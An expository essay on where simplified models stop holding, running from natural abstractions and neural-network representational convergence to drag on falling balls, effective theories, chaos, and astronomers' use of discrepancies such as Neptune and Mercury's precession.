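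### Are abstractions in the world or in the observer?

Other critics argue more generally that abstractions depend on the observer. They say that even temperature involves a choice about how finely to describe the molecules. They see physics as a patchwork of theories for different scales, some connected only by limits at which the description changes abruptly. If they are right, an observer who interacted with the world at a very different scale might need very different abstractions.

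A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis can accept that an abstraction depends on a purpose, because that doesn't make it arbitrary. In the shop example, the shopkeeper chooses what to count and how large an error she can tolerate, and someone trying to catch a thief in the back room couldn't merge the rooms at all. But she doesn't choose how often customers move between rooms. Anyone who shares her question and tolerance will find that the merged model works when customers wander and fails when they stay put. The hypothesis also assumes that different minds have similar purposes and observe the world at similar scales.

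### Do neural networks converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues suggested that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they get larger and better, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's theory that what we see is a shadow of an underlying reality. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the idea, a photograph and a sentence are both partial views of the same world, and better models get closer to the structure behind them. If human brains share that structure, models should also become more like brains as they improve.

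A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, and researchers treat two inputs as close if their lists are similar. To compare an image network with a language network, they can take 1,000 photographs with captions, give the photographs to one and the captions to the other, and find each item's ten nearest neighbours in each network. If the two sets of neighbours share three items on average, the score is 0.3. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01. Huh's group used a measure of this kind and found that more capable models scored higher.

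Chance agreement is harder to rule out with some other measures. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making networks wider or deeper can raise their similarity scores even if they have not become more alike. They corrected for this by shuffling the items, so that a photograph no longer went with its own caption, and calculating how high the score could get by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence disappeared from measures that compare the overall arrangement of the items. Networks still agreed on which items were close neighbours, but not on how close they were.

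Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker hypothesis, which they named after Aristotle, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. This would still be substantial agreement, because two networks that put dogs near wolves and chairs near tables have learned something in common, even if the distance from dogs to chairs differs between them. But it isn't clear that the convergence is only local. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. Some compare which items are near each other and others compare distances, so the results might reflect that difference rather than the difference in scale.

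According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), researchers also have not agreed on what the networks are supposed to be converging on, and a model's performance is linked to its similarity to other models only when similarity is measured using nearest neighbours.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores can't show what a network represents, because of what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If part of a network responds to wolves and also to dogs in the snow, it might represent wolves, or it might represent wolves and snowy dogs. A second network that makes the same mistake will group the pictures in the same way, so the two will get a high similarity score whichever of these they represent. The paper suggests looking instead at how a network uses a representation in a task. Causal abstraction takes a similar approach,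 since it tests a summary by changing something and observing what happens.

Closer comparisons of individual networks give mixed results too. Chan, Lang and Jenner list studies in which separately trained image networks developed similar internal circuits and learned to classify examples in a similar order. But they also cite a 2015 study that found features in some networks that were missing from others. In a 2019 study, copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their training runs generalized differently to new tasks. In a 2023 study, networks trained on problems in group theory, a branch of algebra, learned different representations even with the same architecture and order of examples.

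Critics of the convergence hypotheses have a simpler explanation for the remaining agreement. The networks learn from photographs and text that people chose to produce, mostly about objects of a size people can see and handle. Networks with similar designs and data might well end up alike without having learned anything about reality in general. Defenders can answer that the data are becoming more varied and now include satellite images, medical scans and protein structures. The critics reply that people also designed the instruments used to collect these data and decided what to record.

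Both explanations predict that networks trained on human photographs and captions will agree, so more comparisons of such networks can't distinguish between them. Comparing networks trained on measurements of the same system at very different scales would be more informative, for example one trained on the motions of individual molecules and another on thermometer readings.

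## How can theory show where a model stops holding?

Lumpability and exact transformation are tests for simplified models that introduce no error. When a model does introduce error, its users can estimate it most easily if a fuller theory exists. They don't have to use the fuller theory for every calculation, because a rough estimate of what the simpler model neglects is often enough.

### Two falling balls

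Suppose someone drops a bowling ball and a table-tennis ball from a height h of 20 metres. If there were no air, both would land at

√(2gh) = 19.8 metres per second

The fuller theory includes drag, the force of the air on a moving object:

drag = CρAv²/2

Here v is the ball's speed, ρ the density of the air, A the area of the ball's cross-section and C the drag coefficient, which depends mainly on shape. A falling ball speeds up until the drag equals its weight. For a ball of mass m, this happens at the terminal speed

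v_T = √(2mg / CρA)

Newton's second law then gives a landing speed of

v_T · √(1 − e^(−r)), where r = 2gh / v_T²

The table assumes typical masses and diameters for the two balls. The air density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre and the drag coefficient of 0.47 come from *The drag coefficient*, a set of physics course notes.

| | Bowling ball | Table-tennis ball |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 6.35 kg | 2.7 g |
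| Diameter | 21.6 cm | 4 cm |
| Terminal speed | 78 m/s | 8.6 m/s |
| Ratio r | 0.065 | 5.2 |
| Landing speed without air | 19.8 m/s | 19.8 m/s |
| Landing speed with drag | 19.5 m/s | 8.6 m/s |

The ratio r predicts which ball the airless model will get wrong. Drag grows with the square of the speed and equals the weight at the terminal speed, so r is the drag on a ball moving at 19.8 metres per second, divided by the ball's weight. For the table-tennis ball, the drag at that speed, which the model ignores, would be five times the weight.

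This ratio also equals C times the mass of the air in the ball's path, divided by the mass of the ball. The bowling ball weighs over six kilograms and moves through 0.9 kilograms of air. The table-tennis ball weighs less than three grams and moves through 30 grams of air.

Physicists call r dimensionless because its units cancel, so its value is the same in feet as in metres. Any two balls with the same r lose the same fraction of their speed to the air. When r is small, the airless model overestimates the landing speed by a fraction of about r/4. If an error of 1% is acceptable, r can be as large as 0.04, so the airless model holds for drops of up to 12 metres for the bowling ball and 15 centimetres for the table-tennis ball.

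The drag formula has a domain of validity too, which depends on another dimensionless ratio, the Reynolds number. For a ball of diameter d in a fluid of viscosity η, it is

Re = ρdv / η

*On the rise and fall of a ball* (Timmerman and van der Weele, 1999) gives a roughly constant drag coefficient of 0.4 for Reynolds numbers between 1,000 and 200,000. Below a Reynolds number of 1, drag is proportional to the speed rather than its square. At around 250,000, the drag coefficient suddenly drops because the thin layer of air along the ball's surface becomes turbulent.

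The table-tennis ball lands at a Reynolds number of about 23,000, well inside the range. The bowling ball leaves the range about halfway down, but this hardly affects its landing speed. Even if the drag vanished at that point, the ball would land at 19.7 metres per second instead of 19.5. The choice of drag coefficient matters more for the table-tennis ball, which would land at 9.3 metres per second if C were 0.4.

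Such estimates are useful because people judge the effects of air poorly. Galileo wrote that a hundred-pound iron ball dropped from about 60 metres would land two finger-breadths ahead of a one-pound ball. Timmerman and van der Weele calculate a lead of about a metre. They also describe a newspaper report that rifle bullets fired into the air during unrest in Albania came down as fast as they went up, at 700 metres per second, which is what the airless model predicts. A round 12-gram lead bullet has a terminal speed of about 60 metres per second, so at 700 the drag on it would be over 130 times its weight.

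### Newtonian mechanics as a limiting case

The same method shows where Newtonian mechanics itself stops holding. In Einstein's special theory of relativity, the kinetic energy of a body is

E = mc² · (1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1) = (mv²/2) · (1 + 3v²/4c² + 5v⁴/8c⁴ + …)

where c is the speed of light. The factor in front of the series is Newton's formula, so the leading error in that formula is three quarters of v²/c². For the Earth, which moves around the Sun at 30 kilometres per second, this is less than one part in 100 million. It reaches 1% at about 35,000 kilometres per second, or 12% of the speed of light.

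The leading term estimates the error well only while that term is small. At half the speed of light it gives an error of 19%, but the true kinetic energy is 24% above Newton's figure because the later terms are no longer negligible. The error also depends on the quantity being calculated. For momentum, the leading error is half of v²/c², compared with three quarters for kinetic energy.

### Effective theories

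An effective theory covers only a certain range of scales and comes with an estimate of where that range ends. The drag formula belongs to such a theory, which treats air as a continuous fluid. A molecule of air travels about 70 nanometres between collisions, which is roughly two millionths of the diameter of a table-tennis ball but 0.7 of the diameter of a 100-nanometre smoke particle. At that size, the air no longer acts like a continuous fluid, and the formula overestimates the drag.

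Physicists can sometimes estimate where a theory stops holding before they know what theory should replace it. In 1934 Enrico Fermi published a theory of beta decay, a kind of radioactivity, in which four particles interact at a single point. The constant that sets the strength of the interaction corresponds to an energy of about 290 GeV (billion electronvolts). At collision energies of several hundred GeV, the theory gives some outcomes a probability of more than 100%, so it had to fail at or below those energies.

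Fermi's theory actually fails at a lower energy. In 1983 physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found the W boson, which carries the force that Fermi's theory treats as acting at a single point. The W boson's mass corresponds to about 80 GeV. Many decays involve far less energy. For one that releases 0.1 GeV, the theory is off by only about (0.1/80)², or one or two parts in a million.

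Physicists usually write the error of an effective theory as

error ≈ k · (E/Λ)ⁿ

where E is the energy of the process, Λ the energy at which the theory fails and n a whole number. They often don't know k and assume that it is somewhere near 1. This is reasonable if nothing makes k unusually large, but it makes the formula an estimate and not a guaranteed limit.

### Small effects that build up

A ratio of forces compares them at one moment, but a small force can have a large effect if it acts for long enough. Suppose sunlight pushes a spacecraft with an acceleration of 10⁻⁷ metres per second squared, about a sixty-thousandth of the Sun's pull. Ignoring an acceleration a makes the predicted position wrong by roughly at²/2 after a time t. Here the error is 37 kilometres after ten days and 340 kilometres after thirty. Relativity changes the Sun's pull on Mercury by an even smaller fraction,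 and astronomers could detect it only because its effect on the orbit accumulates.

A small force can also build up a motion by adding energy in every cycle, as the wind did to the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State. The philosopher Ronald Laymon describes the engineers' reasoning in *Applying Idealized Scientific Theories to Engineering* (1989). Leon Moisseiff and his design team made the bridge strong enough to withstand the sideways drag of winds well over 100 miles per hour. They left out lift, the wind's vertical force, as engineers generally did, because it is small compared with the weight of a bridge and its traffic.

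In November 1940, four months after the Tacoma bridge opened, a wind of about 40 miles per hour twisted it until it broke. As the deck twisted, the lift on it changed in a way that strengthened the twisting. Earlier bridges had been too stiff for this to matter, but the Tacoma bridge was far more slender. Its width was 1/72 of its span, compared with 1/47 to 1/14 for other long suspension bridges. One reviewer of the design had noticed this and recommended a wider deck. Other consultants replied that the theory gave no cause for concern. They were right about the forces the theory included, but it left out the changes in lift caused by twisting.

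### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors multiply instead of adding up. An initial error δ₀ grows, on average, as

δ(t) = δ₀ · e^(λt)

until it is as large as the system allows. The constant λ measures how fast nearby starting points separate. If the tolerance is Δ, predictions are useful up to the forecasting horizon

T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ₀)

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days and the initial temperatures are off by 0.1 degrees. The error reaches 3.2 degrees after ten days. Measuring the initial temperatures a thousand times more accurately would delay this by only about 20 days.

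Even an exactly correct model of the solar system can predict the planets' positions only so far ahead. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that errors in the positions of the inner planets grow about tenfold every ten million years. An uncertainty of 15 metres in the Earth's position today would therefore grow to 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, in 100 million years.

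Forecasters find how far ahead a model can predict by running it several times from slightly different starting points and seeing when the runs diverge. Comparing forces doesn't reveal this limit. Beyond it, the model may still predict other quantities. For example, a model that can't forecast the temperature on a particular day next summer may give a good estimate of the average for July.

### Scale models that cannot match two ratios

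If two systems have the same dimensionless ratios, measurements on one carry over to the other, which is why engineers can test a small model of a ship. But engineers cannot always match every ratio that matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the water resistance of a ship is not simply 100 times that of its 1:100 model, and finding the true relation takes a thorough study.

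A ship loses energy to waves and to friction with the water. The waves depend on the Froude number, v/√(gL), where v is the ship's speed and L is its length, and the friction depends on the Reynolds number. Suppose a 200-metre ship travels at 10 metres per second and its model is two metres long. To match the Froude number, engineers must tow the model at 1 metre per second. To match the Reynolds number in the same water, they would have to tow it at 1,000 metres per second. They could match both numbers at 1 metre per second in a liquid whose ratio of viscosity to density was a thousandth of water's, but no such liquid is available.

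In the 1870s the English engineer William Froude got around this by matching the waves and calculating the friction separately. In this example, an engineer would measure the model's total resistance, subtract its calculated friction, multiply the rest by a million (the cube of the scale) and add the full-sized ship's calculated friction. The method works as long as the two kinds of resistance hardly affect each other, and an engineer can't confirm that from the towing test alone.

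### Laymon's monotonicity condition

People usually expect a model to improve when they make it more realistic. Laymon, in *Using Scott Domains to Explicate the Notions of Approximate and Idealized Data*, calls a theory monotonic if it gives better predictions when someone feeds it more realistic data. Liu, in *Confirming Idealized Theories and Scientific Realism*, states the condition for a series of predictions P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, each from a less idealized description than the one before. If P_E is the measured value, then

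|Pⱼ − P_E| < |Pᵢ − P_E| whenever j is greater than i

A scientist can also keep the theory fixed and make the experiment more ideal, as Galileo did when he polished his board.

The condition can fail even for a children's ball. Timmerman and van der Weele consider a light ball with a radius of 15 centimetres, thrown straight up at 5 metres per second. Without air, it would come back after 1.02 seconds. Their formula gives 0.90 seconds with drag, and 1.15 seconds with both drag and buoyancy, the upward push of the surrounding air. They leave out the air that the ball carries along with it, which would make the flight longer still. Adding drag alone therefore makes the airless model more realistic but less accurate.

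The reason is that the two corrections have opposite effects on the time of flight. For a dropped ball, both corrections lower the landing speed, so the airless figure of 19.8 metres per second is an upper limit even for someone who can't calculate either correction. Laymon points out that engineers use idealized models this way, with the ideal heat engine as the standard example. Friction and heat leaks only make an engine less efficient, so no real engine can be more efficient than the ideal one.

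Laymon mainly wanted to explain how scientists can confirm a theory that they only ever apply to false descriptions. In his view, a theory gains support if removing its idealizations would bring its predictions closer to the measurements, because this suggests that the errors came from the idealizations and not the theory.

Liu thinks the strict condition is too strong. Newtonian mechanics would fail it in the case of the children's ball, although nothing is wrong with the theory there. A weaker version, which requires only that some corrections help, may accept too many theories. Laymon himself recognized that a false theory can be monotonic, and raised the possibility of ever more realistic theories of phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning materials released. Wheeler, in *Idealization, scientific realism, and the improvement model of confirmation*, rejects the whole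 approach as deeply flawed.

The condition is still useful for checking a single model. Someone who adds one correction should estimate the other corrections of similar size before assuming the model has improved.

### Singular limits

In the examples so far, the idealized model's error approaches zero as the neglected factor does. Frigg calls such limits regular. In a singular limit, behaviour at the limit differs from behaviour arbitrarily close to it.

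His example is a rubber cylinder that someone squashes until its circular end becomes an ellipse. Measured from its centre, the ellipse is α high and 1/α wide. Its area is π · α · (1/α), which is π however flat the ellipse gets. But when α is exactly zero, the ellipse becomes an infinitely long line, which has no area, so nobody could learn the area of even a very flat ellipse by studying the line.

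The air around a ball has a singular limit too. At a high Reynolds number, viscosity has little direct effect on most of the flow, but even a slight viscosity slows a thin layer of air at the ball's surface. This layer breaks away and leaves a wake behind the ball. As the Reynolds number rises from 1,000 to 200,000, viscosity becomes 200 times less important by that measure, yet the drag coefficient stays near 0.4. With no viscosity at all, there would be no drag, as the French mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert showed in 1752 for a body moving steadily through a fluid. A modeller who neglected viscosity because its ratio was only 1 in 23,000 would again have the table-tennis ball landing at close to 19.8 metres per second.

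Philosophers disagree about which limits are singular. Batterman (1995), in *Theories between theories*, counts the step from special relativity to Newtonian mechanics as regular, and the steps from wave optics to ray optics and from quantum to classical mechanics as singular. Frigg lists all three as singular, but notes that a limit can be regular for one property and singular for another, which probably explains the disagreement. In the step from special relativity to Newtonian mechanics, the error in kinetic energy shrinks smoothly as the speed falls. But the order of distant events changes abruptly in the limit, because moving observers can disagree about which of two came first for any finite speed of light, and cannot in Newtonian mechanics.

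### What singular limits show

Much of the debate concerns phase transitions, such as melting and boiling. Statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of materials from the behaviour of their molecules, commonly represents a phase transition as a sharp break in a function called the free energy. The function is smooth for any finite number of molecules and has a break only when the number is infinite. Taken literally, this definition implies that ice cannot melt, because any piece of ice contains a finite number of molecules.

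Batterman takes such cases as a sign that phase transitions are emergent, meaning that the theory of molecules can't fully account for them. In his *Response to Belot's "Whose Devil? Which Details?"* (2004), he defends the view that a fundamental theory with a singular limit of this kind is very likely inadequate for explanation.

In *Less is Different*, Butterfield (2011) argues that emergence and reduction are compatible. He defines emergence as behaviour that is new and robust compared with that of a system's parts or of smaller systems, and reduction as deducing one theory from another. Physicists can deduce a sharp break in a system's behaviour from the theory of its molecules by letting the number of molecules go to infinity. A weaker version of this break already appears in finite systems, and he holds that only this version is physically real.

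A crude model of melting shows what he means. Suppose that N water molecules are always either all ice or all liquid. The fraction of the time that they are liquid at a temperature T near the melting point T₀ is then about

1 / (1 + e^(−0.0097 · N · (T − T₀)))

where the constant comes from the heat needed to melt ice. With 1,000 molecules, the fraction rises from 1% to 99% over about one degree. With 10²³ molecules, or about three grams of water, it does so over 10⁻²⁰ degrees. The curve is still smooth, but no thermometer could tell it from a jump.

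Butterfield adds that his examples stop being realistic at very large N, for reasons unrelated to emergence. For instance, a gas that kept growing at a constant density would eventually collapse under its own gravity. The infinite model is therefore useful for systems that are large, but not so large that effects like this matter.

Others question whether the two sides disagree as much as they seem to. According to *Confusions over Reduction and Emergence*, both sides are right because they compare different things. Physicists can reduce thermodynamics to statistical mechanics, and phase transitions still emerge as one goes from a few molecules to many. *Emergence and singular limits* (2012) argues that a singular limit doesn't by itself imply emergence. Its example is an oscillator with a singular limit whose behaviour the lower-level theory can still fully explain.

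Butterfield's argument seems sufficient for prediction, since the finite and infinite models agree on everything anyone could measure in a glass of water, but it is less clear that it settles the question of explanation. At high enough pressure and temperature, the difference between a liquid and its vapour disappears. As a fluid approaches this critical point, the difference in density shrinks roughly as the cube root of the difference between the fluid's temperature and the critical temperature, so it halves when the temperature difference falls to an eighth. Very different fluids follow the same rule, and so do some magnets, with magnetization in place of the density difference. Physicists say these systems belong to one universality class.

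Listing every molecule in one fluid would not explain why another fluid behaves the same way. Batterman and Collin Rice argue that the fluids' membership in the same class explains this, rather than some feature that a model shares with each of them. Critics cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubt that such an explanation can work without common features. The systems do share some, including the number of dimensions and the short range of the forces between their parts, so anyone applying the rule to a new material has to check those features first.

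## How can the limits of a theory be found when no deeper theory is known?

Einstein's theory of gravity lets us estimate the error in Newton's from the dimensionless ratio GM/rc², where G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the attracting body, r is the distance from it and c is the speed of light. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, the ratio is about 25 billionths, so Newton's theory is very accurate there. But for more than two centuries before Einstein completed his theory in 1915, astronomers had no deeper theory to derive this ratio from, and could only compare Newton's predictions with observations.

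### What every prediction takes for granted

Suppose someone breaks a bar magnet in two and hangs the pieces on long threads, close together and at the same height. According to the theory of magnetism, they should swing into a straight line. They won't if there is a strong magnet nearby or a draught in the room. The theory doesn't rule these out, so the prediction depends on the assumption that nothing else is disturbing the pieces. In *Provisoes* (1988), the philosopher Carl Hempel called such assumptions provisos.

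Predictions about the solar system need a proviso too. The force in Newton's second law is the total force on a planet, but an astronomer can only add up the forces they know about. They have to assume that no unknown body is pulling on the planet and that no magnetic, electric or frictional force matters. Hempel concluded that scientists generally can't replace the proviso with a probability. The theory of magnetism, for example, doesn't include how often draughts occur.

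As a result, a wrong prediction doesn't prove a theory wrong, because the proviso may be false instead. Duhem had already argued that scientists can never test a hypothesis by itself, because they need other hypotheses to derive a prediction from it. Hempel thought his own conclusion was stronger. He argued that even a complete set of hypotheses would not be enough to derive a prediction, because a proviso is a claim about one particular case.

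A correct prediction isn't conclusive either because, as Duhem argued, some other law will always fit the same measurements just as well. For example, gravity might weaken with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. No astronomer of Newton's time could have detected the difference, and two leading astronomers took this exponent seriously in the 1890s. Einstein's theory later strengthened Duhem's argument, because it fits the old observations at least as well as Newton's law and nobody had thought of it before.

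### Looking for the source of a discrepancy

Both arguments assume that scientists test a theory by checking whether its predictions are correct. George Smith argues that astronomers tested Newtonian gravity differently. In the three centuries after 1687, he finds only one short period, beginning in 1788, without a widely recognized discrepancy between theory and observation. If a wrong prediction had been enough to reject the theory, astronomers would have rejected it almost immediately. Instead, they worked roughly as follows:

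1. Calculate how a body should move if no forces act on it except the ones in the calculation.
2. Compare the result with observations, and look for a discrepancy with a clear pattern.
3. Treat the discrepancy as a sign of some neglected detail, and look for its physical source.
4. Check that this source has other effects, which someone can confirm independently.
5. Add the source to the calculation, with all its effects, and look for the next discrepancy, which is usually smaller.

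On this account, the theory fails only if astronomers can't find a source compatible with it. The source doesn't have to be gravitational. When Newton could explain only half of the precession of the Moon's orbit, he considered whether the Earth's magnetism might be responsible for the rest. He didn't assume that the magnetic force was as strong as he needed, which would have made the theory impossible to test.

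The French mathematician Alexis Clairaut at first proposed adding a term to the law of gravity to account for the missing half, but in 1749 he found that a more precise calculation gave the full precession. Other discrepancies came from errors in the observations or in the numbers astronomers put into their calculations. For decades, small irregularities in the motion of Uranus led people to search for a "Planet X". The irregularities disappeared in 1993, when Myles Standish recalculated the orbit with a better value for Neptune's mass, which a space probe had measured.

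Most of the sources astronomers found were not new objects. For example, Jupiter overtakes Saturn about every 20 years. If both planets moved in circles around the same point, Jupiter's pull on Saturn before each meeting would cancel its pull afterwards. But their orbits have slightly different centres, so a small effect remains, and its direction depends on where they meet. Saturn covers about two thirds of its orbit between meetings, so for some 450 years two out of every three meetings push it the same way, and then the effect reverses. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked this out in 1785. The effect can shift Saturn by 60 minutes of arc, twice the width of the Moon. Astronomers had long known the shapes of the orbits, but not that those shapes had this effect.

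### Why a leftover error can be good evidence

Smith's best example is a discrepancy in the Moon's motion. In 1919 the mathematician Ernest Brown published tables of the Moon based on more than 1,400 separate gravitational effects. He still had to add one term with no physical explanation to make them match the observations. Without it, the Moon strayed from its calculated position by up to 15 arcseconds, in a slow wave that took about 225 years. (An arcsecond is a sixtieth of a minute of arc.)

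An unknown force might have been acting on the Moon, or the Earth, whose rotation astronomers used as their clock, might not have been turning steadily. If the clock was wrong, every planet should also appear out of place, by an amount proportional to its speed across the sky. The Moon moves about 0.55 arcseconds per second, so an error of 15 arcseconds means the clock was off by 27 seconds. In that time Mercury moves 4.7 arcseconds along its orbit and the Earth moves 1.1. In 1939 Harold Spencer Jones showed that the errors for Mercury, Venus and the Sun followed the same wave as the Moon's and were about the expected size. Atomic clocks have since confirmed that the Earth's rotation varies.

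Smith argues that this is stronger evidence than if Brown's tables had matched the observations from the start. Astronomers adjust the masses and orbits in their calculations to fit what they see, so some of the agreement might come from the adjustments. But for many of Brown's 1,400 terms, a mistake in just one would have distorted or hidden the wave. It is hard to see why tables that merely happened to fit the Moon would leave an error that also appeared in the motion of Mercury.

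Smith reconstructed this method from what astronomers did, because they rarely described it themselves. Leonhard Euler came close to describing it in 1752, when he wrote that if a calculation of Jupiter's or Saturn's motion disagreed with observation, one should doubt the calculation before the theory. According to Stan and colleagues, John Herschel explained the value of such "residual phenomena" in the 1820s and thought the method might be useful in other sciences.

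### Uranus and Neptune

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Over the following decades the planet drifted from its calculated path, and by the mid-1840s it was two minutes of arc out of place. Astronomers could see the drift clearly only because they had already allowed for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn, which disturb Uranus by more than this. Some suggested that the inverse-square law of gravity might hold less exactly beyond Saturn.

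Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each assumed instead that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus and calculated where it should be. In September 1846 Johann Galle, at the Berlin Observatory, pointed a telescope at the place Le Verrier had given and found Neptune within a degree of it.

The calculations were less accurate than this suggests. A heavy planet far away can have much the same effect on Uranus as a lighter one nearby, so the discrepancy wasn't enough to determine both the mass and the distance. Le Verrier and Adams both overestimated Neptune's mass, and both gave it a noticeably elongated orbit, though its real orbit is almost a circle. They got the direction right mainly because Uranus had passed Neptune in 1821, in the middle of the period the observations covered.

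Astronomers had evidence for Neptune that didn't depend on the original discrepancy in Uranus's orbit. Anyone with a good telescope could see the planet's disc. Within weeks, astronomers found a moon orbiting it, which let them calculate its mass, and they later detected its small effect on Saturn. The case for Neptune would have been much weaker if it had been too faint to see.

### Mercury and Vulcan

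In 1859 Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was precessing faster than the pull of the other planets could explain. In 1882 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb put the excess at 43 arcseconds a century. According to his later figures, the orbit turns 575 arcseconds a century relative to the stars, and the other planets account for 532 of them.

Le Verrier again suspected unseen matter, this time a planet or a group of small bodies closer to the Sun than Mercury. A French country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, said he had seen a dark spot cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier visited him, believed him and announced a planet, soon known as Vulcan. Other people reported sightings, including two experienced observers during the total eclipse of 1878, but nobody could work out an orbit that predicted the next appearance. Astronomers from Lick Observatory in California photographed the area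 around the Sun during eclipses in 1901, 1905 and 1908 and found no such planet.

A slightly flattened Sun was another possible explanation, but measurements of the Sun's visible edge showed that it was too round. Newcomb rejected several other arrangements of hidden matter because they would have disturbed Venus, the Earth or Mars in ways that astronomers didn't see.

In 1894 Asaph Hall proposed changing the exponent in Newton's law of gravity from 2 to about 2.00000016. By Newton's formula for precession, this turns Mercury's orbit by about an extra tenth of an arcsecond per revolution, or 43 arcseconds over the 415 revolutions Mercury makes in a century. Newcomb used this correction in his tables, partly because he had to produce accurate predictions. But the same exponent would make the Moon's orbit turn an extra 140 arcseconds a century, and in 1903 Brown showed that the Moon's motion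 allowed only about a quarter of that.

In November 1915 Einstein announced that his new theory gave the missing 43 arcseconds. The table compares his figures with Newcomb's, in arcseconds per century.

| Planet | Excess over Newton's theory, 1895 | Newcomb's correction | Einstein's theory | Excess over Newton's theory, later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 43.4 ± 2.1 | 43.4 | 43.0 | 43.1 ± 0.5 |
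| Venus | 10.6 ± 36.5 | 17.0 | 8.6 | 8.4 ± 4.8 |
| Earth | 6.9 ± 7.8 | 10.5 | 3.8 | 5.0 ± 1.2 |
| Mars | 9.0 ± 3.8 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Newcomb's correction was within the uncertainty for all four planets in 1895, but it was two to four times too large for every planet except the one he had fitted it to. Einstein's figure for Mars looked wrong at first, but the error was in the old measurement.

### Could astronomers have told the two cases apart?

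In 1859 astronomers probably couldn't have known that the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit marked a limit of Newton's theory. Le Verrier attributed it to unseen matter, and thirteen years earlier he had been right to attribute a similar discrepancy in Uranus's orbit to an unseen planet. As the physicist Steven Weinberg remarked, in a passage Smith quotes, no single disagreement between theory and experiment "stands up and waves a flag" to show that it is important. The Moon and two comets also departed from their predicted motions at the time, and none of those discrepancies turned out to threaten Newton's theory.

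Mercury's excess was about 20 times its uncertainty, so it was very unlikely to be a chance measurement error, but its size didn't show what was causing it. A smaller discrepancy in the orbit of Venus, about three times its uncertainty in 1895, vanished when another astronomer redid the work in the 1950s.

The 56 years without an explanation for Mercury did not settle the matter either, because an anomaly in the Moon's motion took much longer to explain fully. In the 1690s Edmond Halley noticed from records of ancient eclipses that the Moon seemed to be speeding up. Laplace appeared to explain this in 1787, but in the 1850s Adams found that Laplace's explanation covered only about half of the effect. Much of the rest came from tides, which slow the Earth's rotation, but researchers did not confirm that the tides were strong enough until about 1920.

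The most useful test of a proposed source was whether it had other effects. Astronomers observed several for Neptune within months, but after fifty years they had none for Vulcan that anyone could observe again. By the time Newcomb died in 1909, astronomers had good reason to suspect the theory, because the explanations had failed one by one on independent grounds. But nobody could show that every possible explanation had been considered. In 1906 the German astronomer Hugo von Seeliger had proposed that thinly spread dust near the Sun was responsible, and some of his colleagues found this convincing.

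Another theory, Einstein's general relativity, settled the question. It had nothing he could adjust to fit Mercury's orbit, and an earlier version had given only 18 arcseconds. Like a proposed new planet, the theory also needed to have other effects that people could confirm. It implied that the Sun bends passing starlight by a certain amount, and astronomers measured this bending during the eclipse of 1919.

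The same choice has come up again with galaxies, whose outer parts rotate faster than the gravity of the matter we can see would explain. Most astronomers infer that there is unseen "dark matter", but a minority would rather change the law of gravity.

### What survived Einstein's theory

Einstein's theory describes gravity as a curvature of space and time instead of a force. Yet Smith finds that every detail astronomers had used Newton's theory to identify still holds. Neptune still explains the drift of Uranus, and the off-centre orbits of Jupiter and Saturn still explain their 900-year cycle.

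Even the evidence against Newton's theory relied on it. Astronomers got the 43 arcseconds by calculating 532 from Newtonian gravity and subtracting that from the total of 575. If the 532 had been badly wrong, the match between Einstein's prediction and the remainder would have meant nothing. Smith therefore counts Mercury as evidence both that Newton's theory is not exact and that it is a very good approximation for the pull of the other planets.

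He concludes that the most secure knowledge from this research is about which details of the solar system affect the planets' motions, and by how much. This knowledge still depends on a theory, because nobody could move Jupiter to see what would happen to Saturn. But the theory only has to be accurate enough for the actual solar system and for ones slightly different from it.

Some of this continuity arose because Einstein required his theory to agree with Newton's wherever gravity is weak and steady, so it isn't surprising that Newtonian results survived. Smith replies that Einstein had no guarantee of finding a theory that met this requirement and also explained Mercury's orbit. That seems right, but the requirement makes the survival of the details weaker evidence than if Einstein had ignored Newton and arrived at the same details.

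The continuity also depended on where astronomers were looking. Gravity in the solar system is unusually weak, as Smith points out, but astronomers could not have learned this from their observations. At the surface of a neutron star, the collapsed core of a dead star, GM/rc² is about 0.2, several million times its value at Mercury. The theory fails badly there, but two hundred years of increasingly accurate predictions gave astronomers no sign of it.

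A theory's long success doesn't support all its parts equally. Under Newton's law of gravitation, a body's pull is proportional to its mass. But astronomers worked out the masses of the Sun and planets from how strongly they pull, then used those masses to calculate the same pull. Their results would have been almost the same if the pull had depended on something other than mass. The first good evidence on whether pull is proportional to mass came in the late nineteenth century, when physicists varied the attracting masses in laboratory experiments.

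Smith concedes that no evidence can rule out a future theory that rejects the Newtonian details. But to be believable, such a theory would have to explain why one discrepancy after another led to the discovery of something real. This is a good answer to the most worrying version of Duhem's argument. It leaves open which equations are right, but any serious alternative now has to account for Neptune.

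It's less clear how far the method extends beyond astronomy. Smith warns against generalizing, because gravity dominates the solar system and most sciences don't study systems with one dominant force. Stan and colleagues are more optimistic and expect a similar account to hold for much of modern physics.

### Cartwright and the banknote

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright draws a much narrower conclusion from successes like these. In *The Dappled World* (1999), she argues that we have reason to believe that a law of physics holds only where a stable arrangement of parts, shielded from outside interference, produces regular behaviour. Scientists and engineers build most of these arrangements. The solar system is a rare natural one, because the planets move through nearly empty space, far from other stars.

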